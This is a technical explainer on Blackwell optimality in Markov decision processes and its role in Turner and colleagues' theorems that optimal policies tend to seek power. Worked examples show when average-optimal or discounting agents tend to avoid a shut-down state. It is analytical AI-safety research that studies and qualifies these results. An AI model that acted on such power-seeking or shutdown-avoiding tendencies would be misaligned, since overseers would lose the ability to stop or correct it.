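# Blackwell optimality and its role in Turner's power-seeking theorems

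## Discounted, average and Blackwell-optimal policies

In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly and collects a reward at every step. A policy, or plan for how the agent acts, is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best available for every discount factor sufficiently close to one. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor for each step of delay. The statistician David Blackwell introduced Blackwell optimality in 1962.

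The limit of no discounting matters to claims about power-seeking AI. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. One part of the result, the tendency to steer towards larger sets of possible final states, covers agents that maximize average reward. An agent that discounts even slightly maximizes something else, so whether that part applies to it depends on how optimal behaviour changes as the discount factor approaches one.

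### The model and a running example

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and, in each state, a set of actions. At every step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Blackwell treated finite MDPs, in which both sets are finite. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An agent could also choose actions at random or based on its whole history, but Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that under each of the criteria below, some policy that assigns a fixed action to each state is optimal, so we can ignore the more complex ones.

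In a small example MDP, the agent begins in a start state that gives zero reward and picks one of three actions, after which it has no more choices.

- Left leads to a state that pays 0.6 per step, from step 1 onwards, forever.
- Right leads through three states that pay 0, and then to a state that pays 1 per step from step 4 onwards.
- Detour is right with one more unpaid state at the front, so the payments of 1 begin at step 5.

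Only the start state offers a choice, so there are three policies, one for each action.

A discounting agent compares policies by fixing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplying the reward at each step t by γᵗ. A policy's discounted value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note that γ can represent impatience, an interest rate, or a chance of 1−γ at every step that the process ends for reasons outside the agent's control. Under the last interpretation, γ = 0.99 means an expected lifetime of 100 steps. A policy is discounted-optimal at γ if no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state.

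Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), the values from the start state are 0.6γ/(1−γ) for left, γ⁴/(1−γ) for right and γ⁵/(1−γ) for detour. Right beats left when γ³ > 0.6, which means γ must be above about 0.843. Right beats detour by γ⁴ at every γ above zero.

| γ | Left | Right | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| 0.86 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.36 |
| 0.90 | 5.40 | 6.56 | 5.90 |
| 0.99 | 59.40 | 96.06 | 95.10 |

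Without discounting, the sum of rewards is infinite for all three policies, so it can't rank them. In 1960, Howard instead used the average reward, which is the limit of the mean reward per step over the first T steps as T goes to infinity. Left averages 0.6. Right and detour both average 1, because a finite number of steps without reward doesn't change the limit, so both are average-optimal. An agent that idled for a million steps before heading right would be average-optimal too.

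### Blackwell's definition and theorem

Blackwell's abstract, which Celebratio Mathematica reprints, describes a system observed "say once a day", an income that depends on the state and the chosen action, and a discount factor β. Howard had already studied the case β = 1, which Blackwell calls substantially more difficult and treats "as a limiting case of β < 1".

In current terms, a policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some γ₀ < 1, it is discounted-optimal at every γ with γ₀ ≤ γ < 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. It was already clear that each γ has an optimal policy, and the theorem added that a single policy is optimal throughout an interval reaching up to one. In the example, *right* is Blackwell-optimal, and γ₀ can be 0.85. The policy *detour* is average-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal, since *right* beats it at every γ above zero.

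(The vocabulary came later. Blackwell called such a policy simply "optimal", according to Sladký, in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*. The present name follows a 1966 paper by the operations researcher Arthur Veinott, as Jonsson (2017), in *On permutations and equity among generations*, recounts.)

The proof is short, and Grand-Clément and Petrik set it out in the form that textbooks now use.

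Under a fixed policy, the value of any state equals the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For all states together, this is v = r + γPv, where v lists the values, r lists the rewards, and P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. This linear system, (I − γP)v = r, has exactly one solution when γ is below one. By Cramer's rule, each state's value is a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in γ, as in the three formulas above.

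The difference between two policies' values from a given state is again a ratio of polynomials in γ, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so the two values either coincide for all γ or are equal at only finitely many γ.

Because there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many crossings, and the last occurs at some γ below 1. Beyond it, no difference changes sign, so the ranking of the policies at each state is fixed. For any γ between the last crossing and 1, some policy is optimal from every state. That policy remains optimal as γ increases toward 1, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

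Brown University's *Blackwell Optimality* argues by contradiction that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. If none did, some policy would be optimal at an infinite sequence of discount factors approaching one, while a single other policy beat it at another such sequence. Their value functions would then cross infinitely often, which is impossible because both are ratios of polynomials.

With finitely many states, the determinants are polynomials of finite degree, and with finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies. The crossings below one are therefore finite in number, so the largest is itself below one. Without finiteness, the crossings can get arbitrarily close to one. Suppose an agent at stage n can either settle for a reward of 1 − 1/n per step forever or wait one step without reward to reach stage n + 1, and there are infinitely many stages. Waiting one more step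 before settling is better whenever γ exceeds 1 − 1/n², which is 0.99 at stage 10 and 0.9999 at stage 100. Every γ has its own best stopping point, but each stopping point is worse than the next once γ is high enough, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

The finite theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain that under discounting, a risk-sensitive agent may do best by changing its rule over time. The counting step then fails because there are infinitely many time-varying rules. When the agent can't see the state directly, an approximate version of the theorem still holds. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell optimality in Markov decision processes with partial observation*, proved that for any chosen margin, some strategy comes within that margin of the optimum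 at every γ close enough to one.

### What average reward leaves out

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal. The reason is an expansion that first appeared, according to Dewanto and Gallagher, in Blackwell's 1962 paper:

value = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches one.

Here g is the policy's average reward per step, and h, the bias, is the total amount by which its rewards exceed a constant reward of g per step (negative if they fall short). For right, γ⁴/(1−γ) equals 1/(1−γ) minus (1 + γ + γ² + γ³). The sum in brackets tends to 4 as γ approaches 1, so g = 1 and h = −4. This means right misses four of the rewards that a constant reward of 1 per step would give. Detour misses five, so it has g = 1 and h = −5. Left has g = 0.6 and h = −0.6.

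As γ approaches one, the first term grows without bound while h stays fixed. A policy with a smaller g than another policy therefore has a lower discounted value once γ is close enough to one, whatever its h, so it can't be Blackwell-optimal. MIT's *Relationship between Discounted and Average-Cost Problems* (2004) uses essentially the same argument, multiplying the inequality between the two expansions by 1−γ and taking the limit, which leaves only the comparison of averages.

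The converse is false, because policies with the same g can have different h. For example, the values of right and detour differ by γ⁴, which tends to 1 as γ → 1, matching the difference between their h values of −4 and −5. At γ = 0.99 this is only about 1% of the total (96.06 against 95.10), but a discounting agent that chooses an exact optimum will never take the detour.

Jonsson argues from three conditions on preferences over reward streams that even a very patient agent should care about one lost step in an infinite future. First, more reward at some step, with no less at any other, is better. Second, adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the preference. Third, the agent is indifferent to postponing a stream by one step if it receives the stream's average reward during the wait. Right has an average reward of 1, so the agent is indifferent to postponing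 it by a step if it receives 1 while waiting. Detour is the same postponement with a reward of 0, so it is worse. Jonsson proved that, for streams from ordinary policies, the three conditions determine the whole ranking, which is by g first and h second. The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which anyone who thinks a finite delay doesn't matter will reject.

Even g and h together don't always identify the Blackwell-optimal policies. Suppose one action brings a single reward of 1 at step 1 and another brings it at step 2, with no reward after that. Both have g = 0 and h = 1. Their values are γ and γ², so the first action is better at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, but they differ only in the terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

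Those terms form a series in powers of 1−γ, which Veinott used in 1969 to define a sequence of optimality criteria numbered n = −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy satisfies criterion n if its value minus that of any other policy, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, is not negative in the limit as γ approaches 1. Criterion −1 is average optimality, and criterion 0 is bias optimality (Blackwell's "near optimality"). A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it satisfies every criterion. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) describes the criteria as comparing coefficients in dictionary order, so later ones matter only if all the earlier ones tie. In an MDP with N states, any policy that satisfies criterion N − 2 is already Blackwell-optimal.

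### Finding the policy and its threshold

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call it the Blackwell discount factor and proved that every finite MDP has one. For a small MDP, the existence proof doubles as a recipe for finding both the policy and the threshold:

1. List the policies, and solve (I − γP)v = r for each, keeping γ as a symbol.
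2. For each pair of policies and each state, set the difference in value to zero and find the largest root below one. The largest of all these roots is the last crossing.
3. Choose any γ above the last crossing and compare values there. The winners are the Blackwell-optimal policies.
4. Find the largest γ at which some other policy ties with a winner from every state. That is the threshold. (If several policies win, any of them will do, since Blackwell-optimal policies have identical values at every γ.)

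In the example, the values of left and right cross at γ = 0.843, those of left and detour at 0.880 (where γ⁴ = 0.6), and those of right and detour only at zero. Right is best at γ = 0.9, with a value of 6.56, and the only policy that ties with it at a positive γ is left, at 0.843, so 0.843 is the threshold. The last crossing, at 0.880, only changes which policy is second, and the row for 0.86 shows left still ahead of detour. In general, the last crossing gives only an upper bound on the threshold. The threshold is the same whether discounting starts at step 0 or step 1 because, as Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) remark in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, discounting every reward by one extra step multiplies all the differences in value by the same positive number.

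The threshold can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik found that earlier papers had confused the two, and built a counterexample. One action has a value of 1 at every γ, a second has 6γ − 8γ², and a third has (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The constant action is optimal up to γ = 1/4, worse than the second action between 1/4 and 1/2, and optimal again from 1/2 onwards. But the third action ties with it at γ = 3/4. Solving the problem there could give the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal, so the threshold is 3/4 and not 1/2. They also showed that which of two policies is better can change any number of times, at any chosen discount factors, so a policy that is optimal at 0.9 and 0.99 may not be optimal at 0.999.

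Listing policies soon becomes impractical. Ten states with two actions each give 1,024 policies and 523,776 pairs. Allamigeon and colleagues proved that the threshold, if it is above zero, is always a crossing between two policies that differ in a single state, which leaves only 5,120 pairs to check. Anyone who knows an upper bound on the threshold can solve one discounted problem at a γ above that bound without computing any crossings, though the threshold can be very close to one.

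The threshold also gives a meaning to optimality "at γ = 1". Turner and colleagues define the set of optimal policies there as the limit of the sets of discounted-optimal policies as γ rises to one. The discounted-optimal set stops changing above the threshold, so the limit is the set of Blackwell-optimal policies. In the example, this set contains only right, whereas the set of average-optimal policies also contains detour.

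## Which power-seeking theorems hold at which discount rates

Turner and colleagues fix an environment (its states, actions and transition probabilities) and prove what optimal policies usually look like as the reward function varies. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The theorems cover different ranges of the discount rate γ, and the one behind the claim about shutdown covers the smallest range. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on the same model, and doubts that they support the case for catastrophic risk.

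A small fork illustrates the definitions. From a start state, the action *stop* leads to state A, which the agent can never leave. The action *go* leads to state B, where the agent can stay forever or move to state C, which it can never leave.

### POWER and optimality probability

POWER measures how well an optimal agent would do from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

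V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted value any policy achieves from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The remaining total usually grows without bound as γ approaches one, so the factor (1−γ)/γ converts it into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. From A, the agent collects A's reward at every later step, so A's POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. From B, the agent can collect the better of B's and C's rewards at every later step, so B's POWER is the mean of the larger of two draws, 2/3, and neither value depends on γ.

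POWER varies with γ if the agent can't stay in the state it prefers. If C sent the agent back to B, the agent could collect C's reward only every other step. B's POWER would then be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average, so *go* seeks more POWER than *stop*. How often an action is optimal is a separate property. Its optimality probability is the probability, under the chosen distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes it.

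Let a, b and c be the rewards of the three states in the original fork. *Stop* is worth a per step, and *go* is worth (1−γ)b + γ·max(b, c) per step. Because a is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that *go* is worth more than *stop* equals the expected value of *go*, which is (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. This probability is 1/2 at γ = 0, when only the next step counts, and rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

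### Orbits and "most" reward functions

All these numbers depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, *stop* is certain to be optimal and A has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid picking a distribution by comparing each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all reward functions made by permuting which state gets which reward.

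*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: death by a ghost, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since ties are ignored and equal counts are enough. A reward function that assigns the same reward to every state is alone in its orbit and trivially satisfies every such claim about optimality. Turner and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the reverse inequality does not also hold for most reward functions, so that in at least one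 orbit more members strictly satisfy the original inequality than strictly reverse it.

The same definition works for distributions over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The orbit then has one member, so "most" becomes an ordinary inequality, and the theorem about orbits yields a statement about the uniform rewards above.

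The proofs work by swapping rewards. A larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller set if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the fork, exchanging A and B turns "stay at A" into "stay at B".

1. Take any reward function under which the best option in the smaller set is worth x, and the best in the larger set is worth only y, with y less than x.
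2. Exchange the rewards of the paired states. The copy inside the larger set is now worth x, so the larger set is worth at least x.
3. The smaller set is now worth what its copy was worth before the exchange, which is at most y. The larger set wins.
4. Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never end up as the same one. Every member of the orbit that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger set.

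The exchange must swap states in pairs. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample that rotates three states instead. As proportions of time, one option spends 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the three states, and the other spends 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Rotating the states turns the first option into the second, yet the first is better under two of the three reward functions that give a positive reward in only one state.

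Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the counting result. If n different permutations each turn a reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, and all the results are distinct, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the Pac-Man example, death can be swapped with either of two fruits, so the ratio is at least two to one.

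### Two meanings of γ = 1

Definition 4.1 in Turner and colleagues' paper uses the limit of the discounted-optimal sets as γ approaches 1, and so the Blackwell-optimal policies, although Blackwell's name doesn't appear in the main text. The limit exists by Lemma E.35, which relies on a 1968 result by Steven Lippman that two policies' patterns of visits to states can trade places in the ranking at most 2N + 1 times as γ varies in an environment with N states. Summing this over all pairs of patterns and all starting states gives a finite bound on how many different optimal sets can occur as γ goes from 0 to 1.

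For the fork, the bound is 36, but no reward function produces more than three different sets. The lemma limits the number of changes but not the discount rate at which the last one occurs, so it gives no estimate of the Blackwell threshold.

Definition 6.11 instead uses average-optimal policies and describes them with recurrent state distributions (RSDs). An RSD is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state from a given start. The fork has three RSDs from the start state: all the time in A, all in B, or all in C. If C sent the agent back to B, alternating between them would give an RSD with half the time in each. A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share.

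RSDs leave out states that the agent only passes through, because those states have a share of zero. Average reward therefore can't separate *right* from *detour* in the earlier example. The two definitions are easy to confuse because the paper's heading for its average-reward theorems is also "When γ = 1".

The distinction does not affect POWER. By Lemma E.51, POWER at γ = 1, which is the limit of POWER as γ rises to one, equals the highest available average reward per step, averaged over reward functions. This value is the same whichever of several tied policies achieves it, but optimality probability depends on how ties break.

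### The results and their ranges

| Result | Range | What must contain a copy | Conclusion for most reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | Every γ from 0 to 1 | One state's options, matched step by step, must contain a copy of another's | The state with more options has at least as much POWER |
| Proposition 6.9 | Every γ from 0 to 1 | The options after one action, matched step by step, must contain a copy of those after another | The action with more options seeks at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal |
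| Proposition 6.12 | γ = 1 | One state's RSDs must contain a copy of another's | The state with more RSDs has at least as much POWER |
| Theorem 6.13 | Average reward only | One set of RSDs must contain a copy of another | Average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set |
| Corollary 6.14 | Average reward only | Nothing further, if there are at least two states in which the agent can stay forever | Average-optimal policies tend not to stay in any particular one of them |

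At the endpoint γ = 1, Proposition 6.9 uses the limit in Definition 4.1. It therefore covers Blackwell-optimal policies, which Theorem 6.13 does not.

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every discount factor because the copy matches the original at every step, so discounting affects both equally, but few environments are that symmetric. Proposition 6.9's claim about POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the present state after taking the action with fewer options. Its claim about optimality requires that the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking one of the two actions, or an equivalent one, in the present state. Otherwise a third action might lead to some of the same states, and the swap would change its value too.

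Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 compare only where the agent can end up, which makes them much easier to apply. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its RSDs fall into three matching groups, one for each room, however long the corridors between them are. Theorem 6.13 requires that the two sets being compared share no states with the remaining RSDs, again so that the swap leaves those RSDs unchanged. This requirement doesn't apply to any remaining RSD that is never the unique best, such as one that divides time between two states when the agent could stay in either. Irregular randomness in the environment can still prevent the groups from matching.

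### A shutdown example

Suppose a start state has two actions. *Off* leads immediately to a shut-down state. *On* leads through m ≥ 1 corridor states, and from the last one the agent can choose any of three final states. The agent can never leave the shut-down state or any of the final states.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. After *off*, the agent stays in one state from step 1 onwards. After *on*, every path passes through at least one corridor state before it reaches a final state. Exchanging states can't turn a path that stays in one state into a path that moves through several. The options after *on* therefore contain no copy of the option after *off*, even though there are three times as many of them.

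If the environment let the agent stay in the first corridor state forever, swapping that state with the shut-down state would supply the copy, and *on* would tend to be optimal at every γ.

Theorem 6.13 applies unchanged. The start state has four RSDs, one for the shut-down state and one for each final state. The corridor doesn't appear in them because its long-run share of time is zero, whether m is 1 or 1,000. Exchanging the shut-down state with any final state maps the shut-down RSD to one of the other three. There are no other RSDs, so the theorem's condition on the remaining ones holds automatically. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to end up in a final state, and since *off* can't lead to one, they tend to choose *on*.

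With independent uniform rewards, staying on is average-optimal exactly when one of the three final states has the highest of the four rewards. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability is 3/4. Counting orbits also gives a lower bound of 3/4. The shut-down state can swap with each of the three final states, so the ratio is three to one, and Turner proves in his thesis that, under suitable conditions on the swaps, a ratio of n to one implies a probability of at least n/(n+1) for independent, identically distributed rewards.

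Some orbits consist mostly of ties. With m = 10 there are 15 states, so there are 15 reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. Under average reward, one of them makes *off* strictly better and three make *on* strictly better. The other 11 give a reward only in the start state or the corridor, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions. The theorem holds by three to one, but that ratio counts only four of the 15 reward functions. An agent that discounts would not be indifferent to a reward in the corridor.

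Corollary 6.14 gives the general form of the argument and is the source of the paper's claim that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. It limits only where such agents stay. For example, it implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever in one exact spot in a room, though they may well cross it. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in the full Pac-Man game when moving left means immediate death and the other directions keep thousands of RSDs within reach. Average-optimal policies tend not to move left, even though most of the reward functions in question don't resemble the game's score.

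### What carries back to γ near one

By Lemma 5.3, POWER is continuous in γ, including at γ = 1. So if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 for a given reward distribution, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. In the shutdown example with uniform rewards, the shut-down state has POWER 1/2. At γ = 1, the first corridor state has POWER 3/4, which is the mean of the largest of three draws. *On* therefore also seeks more POWER at every γ in some interval just below 1.

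How far below γ = 1 the result holds depends on the environment and the distribution, and the lemma alone doesn't determine it. Ties are also a problem for claims about most reward functions, because two states may have equal POWER at γ = 1 for some members of an orbit, and continuity doesn't determine which state has more POWER just below 1.

The lemma concerns POWER, not optimality, so it doesn't imply that an agent with γ = 0.999 will probably choose *on*. Turner and colleagues left the connection between average optimality and optimality at γ near one to future work, and only conjectured that optimal policies with γ near one tend to accumulate resources.

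An action can seek more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Appendix B describes an environment with uniform rewards where, at γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability 1/3, and northeast with probability 2/3.

A layout with four states reproduces these numbers. North leads from the start to X, then to Y and then to Z, while northeast leads straight to Y. The agent can stay in X, Y or Z indefinitely but can't go back. Going north leaves three states to settle in, with a mean best reward of 3/4, and going northeast leaves two, with a mean of 2/3. But two times in three, Y or Z has the highest reward, and going through X only delays the agent by a step, so any agent with γ close enough to one will go northeast.

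The two measures differ because POWER depends on how much reward an action gains, while optimality probability depends only on how often the action is optimal. Going north brings a higher reward at every step forever if X is best, and otherwise loses about one step's difference in reward, which vanishes from the average.

Definitions 4.1 and 6.11 rank the two actions in opposite orders. Under average reward the lost step doesn't matter, and the agent can reach all three places by going north, so north is average-optimal for every reward function and northeast for only two-thirds of them. In the limit of discounting, north is optimal for only one-third. Theorem 6.13 is still correct about where the agent ends up, but it doesn't determine the agent's first move when both actions lead to some of the same final states. This problem doesn't arise in the shutdown example, because *off* and *on*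 have no final state in common.

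## Extending the shutdown result to agents that discount

Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximize average reward. Extending it to agents with a fixed discount factor γ, such as 0.99, takes two steps. The first goes from average-optimal to Blackwell-optimal policies, and the second goes from the limit as γ approaches 1 to one particular γ. Turner took the first step in his 2022 thesis. It barely weakens the result except where rewards tie, but the second step can weaken it much more.

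### From average to Blackwell optimality

Turner writes in the thesis that the theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to discount factors near one. To extend it, he starts from the fact that every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal. Let D be any set of RSDs, the long-run shares of time that policies spend in each state. If some Blackwell-optimal policy has an RSD in D, then D contains an average-optimal RSD. The probability that some Blackwell-optimal policy has an RSD in D is therefore at most the probability that some average-optimal policy does (Lemma F.280).

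It can be lower, but Proposition F.281 shows that for a given reward function this requires a coincidence:

1. Suppose D contains an average-optimal RSD, but no Blackwell-optimal policy ends up in D.
2. Some Blackwell-optimal policy exists, so it must end up in an RSD outside D. That RSD is average-optimal too.
3. Two different RSDs therefore tie for the highest average reward.
4. The average reward of an RSD is a weighted sum of the state rewards, so a tie means that the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation exactly. There are finitely many pairs of RSDs, and so finitely many such equations. The solutions of each form a flat slice of the space of reward functions, with zero volume.

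The two criteria can thus disagree only on a set of measure zero. If the rewards come from a continuous distribution, the two probabilities are equal (Corollary F.282).

Theorem 6.13 counts members of orbits, so Turner also needed the two criteria to agree for every member of an orbit. The set where they disagree has zero volume. With N states there are N! permutations, and the union of N! permuted copies of that set still has zero volume. The two criteria therefore agree for every member of almost every orbit (Corollary F.283), and the theorem's count applies unchanged to Blackwell-optimal policies.

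In the shutdown example with independent uniform rewards, staying on is therefore Blackwell-optimal with probability 3/4, the same as under average reward. An orbit has finitely many members, so the largest of their Blackwell thresholds is below one. For discount factors above that threshold, the count also holds for ordinary discounting agents. But each orbit has its own threshold, and nothing so far rules out thresholds arbitrarily close to one.

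### Reward functions with ties

Turner illustrates the exception with an environment in which going up reaches more states than going down. In an eight-state version, *up* leads from the start state through four corridor states to a single final state. Two other actions lead down, each directly to its own final state. The agent can never leave a final state.

Suppose one state pays 1 and the rest pay 0, which gives an orbit of eight reward functions.

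| Criterion | Up strictly better | Down strictly better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Average reward doesn't depend on the reward in the corridor, so down is optimal for more reward functions in the orbit than up, by two to one. A discounting agent collects any reward in the corridor, which makes up optimal more often, by five to two, however close γ is to one. Theorem 6.13 is correct about this orbit, but its conclusion doesn't carry over to Blackwell-optimal policies.

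The same thing can happen with shutdown. Take the version with ten corridor states and 15 states in all, and let one state pay −1 and the rest 0. Under average reward, staying on is strictly better if the −1 is in the shut-down state, and the other 14 reward functions are ties. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, though, *off* is strictly better for the ten reward functions that put the cost in the corridor. Staying on is better for one, and four are ties. An agent that discounts at all would rather shut down than pay a cost on the way to final states that are worth no more than being off. (If the single reward is +1 instead, the corridor favours staying on, by 13 to 1. Ties can break either way.)

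How much this matters depends on where reward functions come from. "Measure zero" applies to rewards drawn from a continuous range, but people seldom write reward functions that way. A programmer who assigns a reward of 1 to completing a task and 0 to everything else gives nearly every state the same reward. If the agent collects that 1 only once, all the final states tie at zero. Turner and colleagues caution that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The same caution applies to whole orbits. The orbits that Corollary F.283 excludes have measure zero, but they include many of the simplest reward functions a person might write.

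Breaking the ties with a little noise doesn't help much. In the eight-state example, suppose one state keeps its reward of 1 and the other seven get distinct rewards between 0 and 0.001. The orbit now has 40,320 members and no ties, so the corollary applies, and down is Blackwell-optimal for two-thirds of them. At γ = 0.99, however, up is still better for at least five-eighths, because a reward of 1 in the corridor has a discounted value of at least 0.96, while a final state that gives a reward of 0.001 per step forever is worth less than 0.1.

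An example shows how close to 1 γ may have to be. Suppose the reward is 1 in the first corridor state, 0.01 in one of the lower final states, and 0 elsewhere. Going up has a discounted return of γ and going down to that final state has a return of 0.01γ/(1−γ), so down is better only when γ > 0.99. If the final state's reward is ε instead of 0.01, down is better only when γ > 1 − ε. Down has the higher average reward for every positive ε, but no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

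### From the limit to a fixed discount factor

Proposition E.36 in Turner and colleagues' paper shows that an optimality probability converges to its value at γ = 1 as γ approaches 1, but it doesn't give a rate. Intuitively, each reward function has a Blackwell threshold below 1, so the share of reward functions with thresholds above γ shrinks to zero.

In the shutdown example the rate is easy to work out. *Off* pays the shut-down state's reward at every step from step 1. *On* pays the m corridor rewards first and then, from step m + 1, the best of the three final rewards. As shares of the total discounted weight from step 1 onwards, the corridor gets 1 − γᵐ and the final state gets γᵐ. With independent uniform rewards the corridor averages 1/2 and the best final reward averages 3/4, so the expected value of *on*, per step, is

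(1 − γᵐ)/2 + 3γᵐ/4 = 1/2 + γᵐ/4.

The shut-down state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so this is also the probability that staying on is optimal.

| γ | m = 1 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.50001 |
| 0.99 | 0.7475 | 0.592 |
| 0.999 | 0.7498 | 0.726 |
| Limit as γ → 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agent's tendency to stay on depends on the length of the corridor relative to its horizon, 1/(1−γ). When m = 100 and γ = 0.99, the two are equal, and the agent's extra tendency to stay on is barely a third of what it would be in the limit as γ approaches 1. With m = 100, γ must be above 0.9995 to bring the probability within 0.01 of 3/4.

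The probability never falls below 1/2 here because the rewards are uniform. Suppose each state's reward is instead the largest of nine uniform draws, which averages 0.9. With m = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the final states carry almost no weight, and staying on is worth close to the corridor's average of 0.9 per step. The shut-down state's reward exceeds 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. So *off* is optimal about 61% of the time, although in the limit staying on is still optimal with probability 3/4. An agent with γ = 0.99 can therefore tend to shut down in an environment where, by Theorem 6.13, an average-optimal agent tends to stay on.

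### How close to one the threshold can be

For an arbitrary environment, a discount rate that is certain to be above the Blackwell threshold must depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary, as the ε example shows. The usual assumption is that the rewards are integers between −W and W and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Let n be the number of states.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a bound that needs no assumption about how the states connect. They treated the threshold as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and applied a general theorem on how close two roots can be. The bound is extremely conservative. With ten states, deterministic transitions and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it guarantees only that the threshold is below 1 by at least about 10⁻¹⁵⁴.

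Allamigeon and colleagues improved on this by comparing only policies that differ in one state, and by writing the polynomials in terms of the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to one. A polynomial with integer coefficients no larger than H has no positive root below 1/(2H), so a limit on the coefficients limits how small the interest rate at the threshold can be. Their Theorem 4.6 states that, at the threshold,

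γ/(1−γ) ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the same ten-state case the right-hand side is 1,848, so any γ above 0.9995 is safe.

With random transitions, the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable. For every n, M and W, Theorem 4.8 gives an environment in which γ/(1−γ) at the threshold is at least (2W−1)Mⁿ⁻¹. When W = 1, the agent can wait at the start for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to try for the first link of a chain. Each link succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states and M = 10, the agent needs nine successes in a row, and trying is worthwhile only if γ is within about 10⁻⁹ of one.

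In deterministic environments the threshold is less extreme, but it can still be very close to 1. For fixed W, Theorem 5.22 implies that γ/(1−γ) at the threshold grows no faster than exp(c√n log n) for some constant c, which is slower than exponential growth in n. Theorem 4.11 gives environments, for infinitely many n, in which this ratio exceeds W·exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)) for another constant c′, a bound that eventually outgrows any power of n. In these environments the agent chooses between a reward of zero forever and a long loop of gains and losses that very nearly cancel. The paper describes closing the gap between the two rates as an important open problem.

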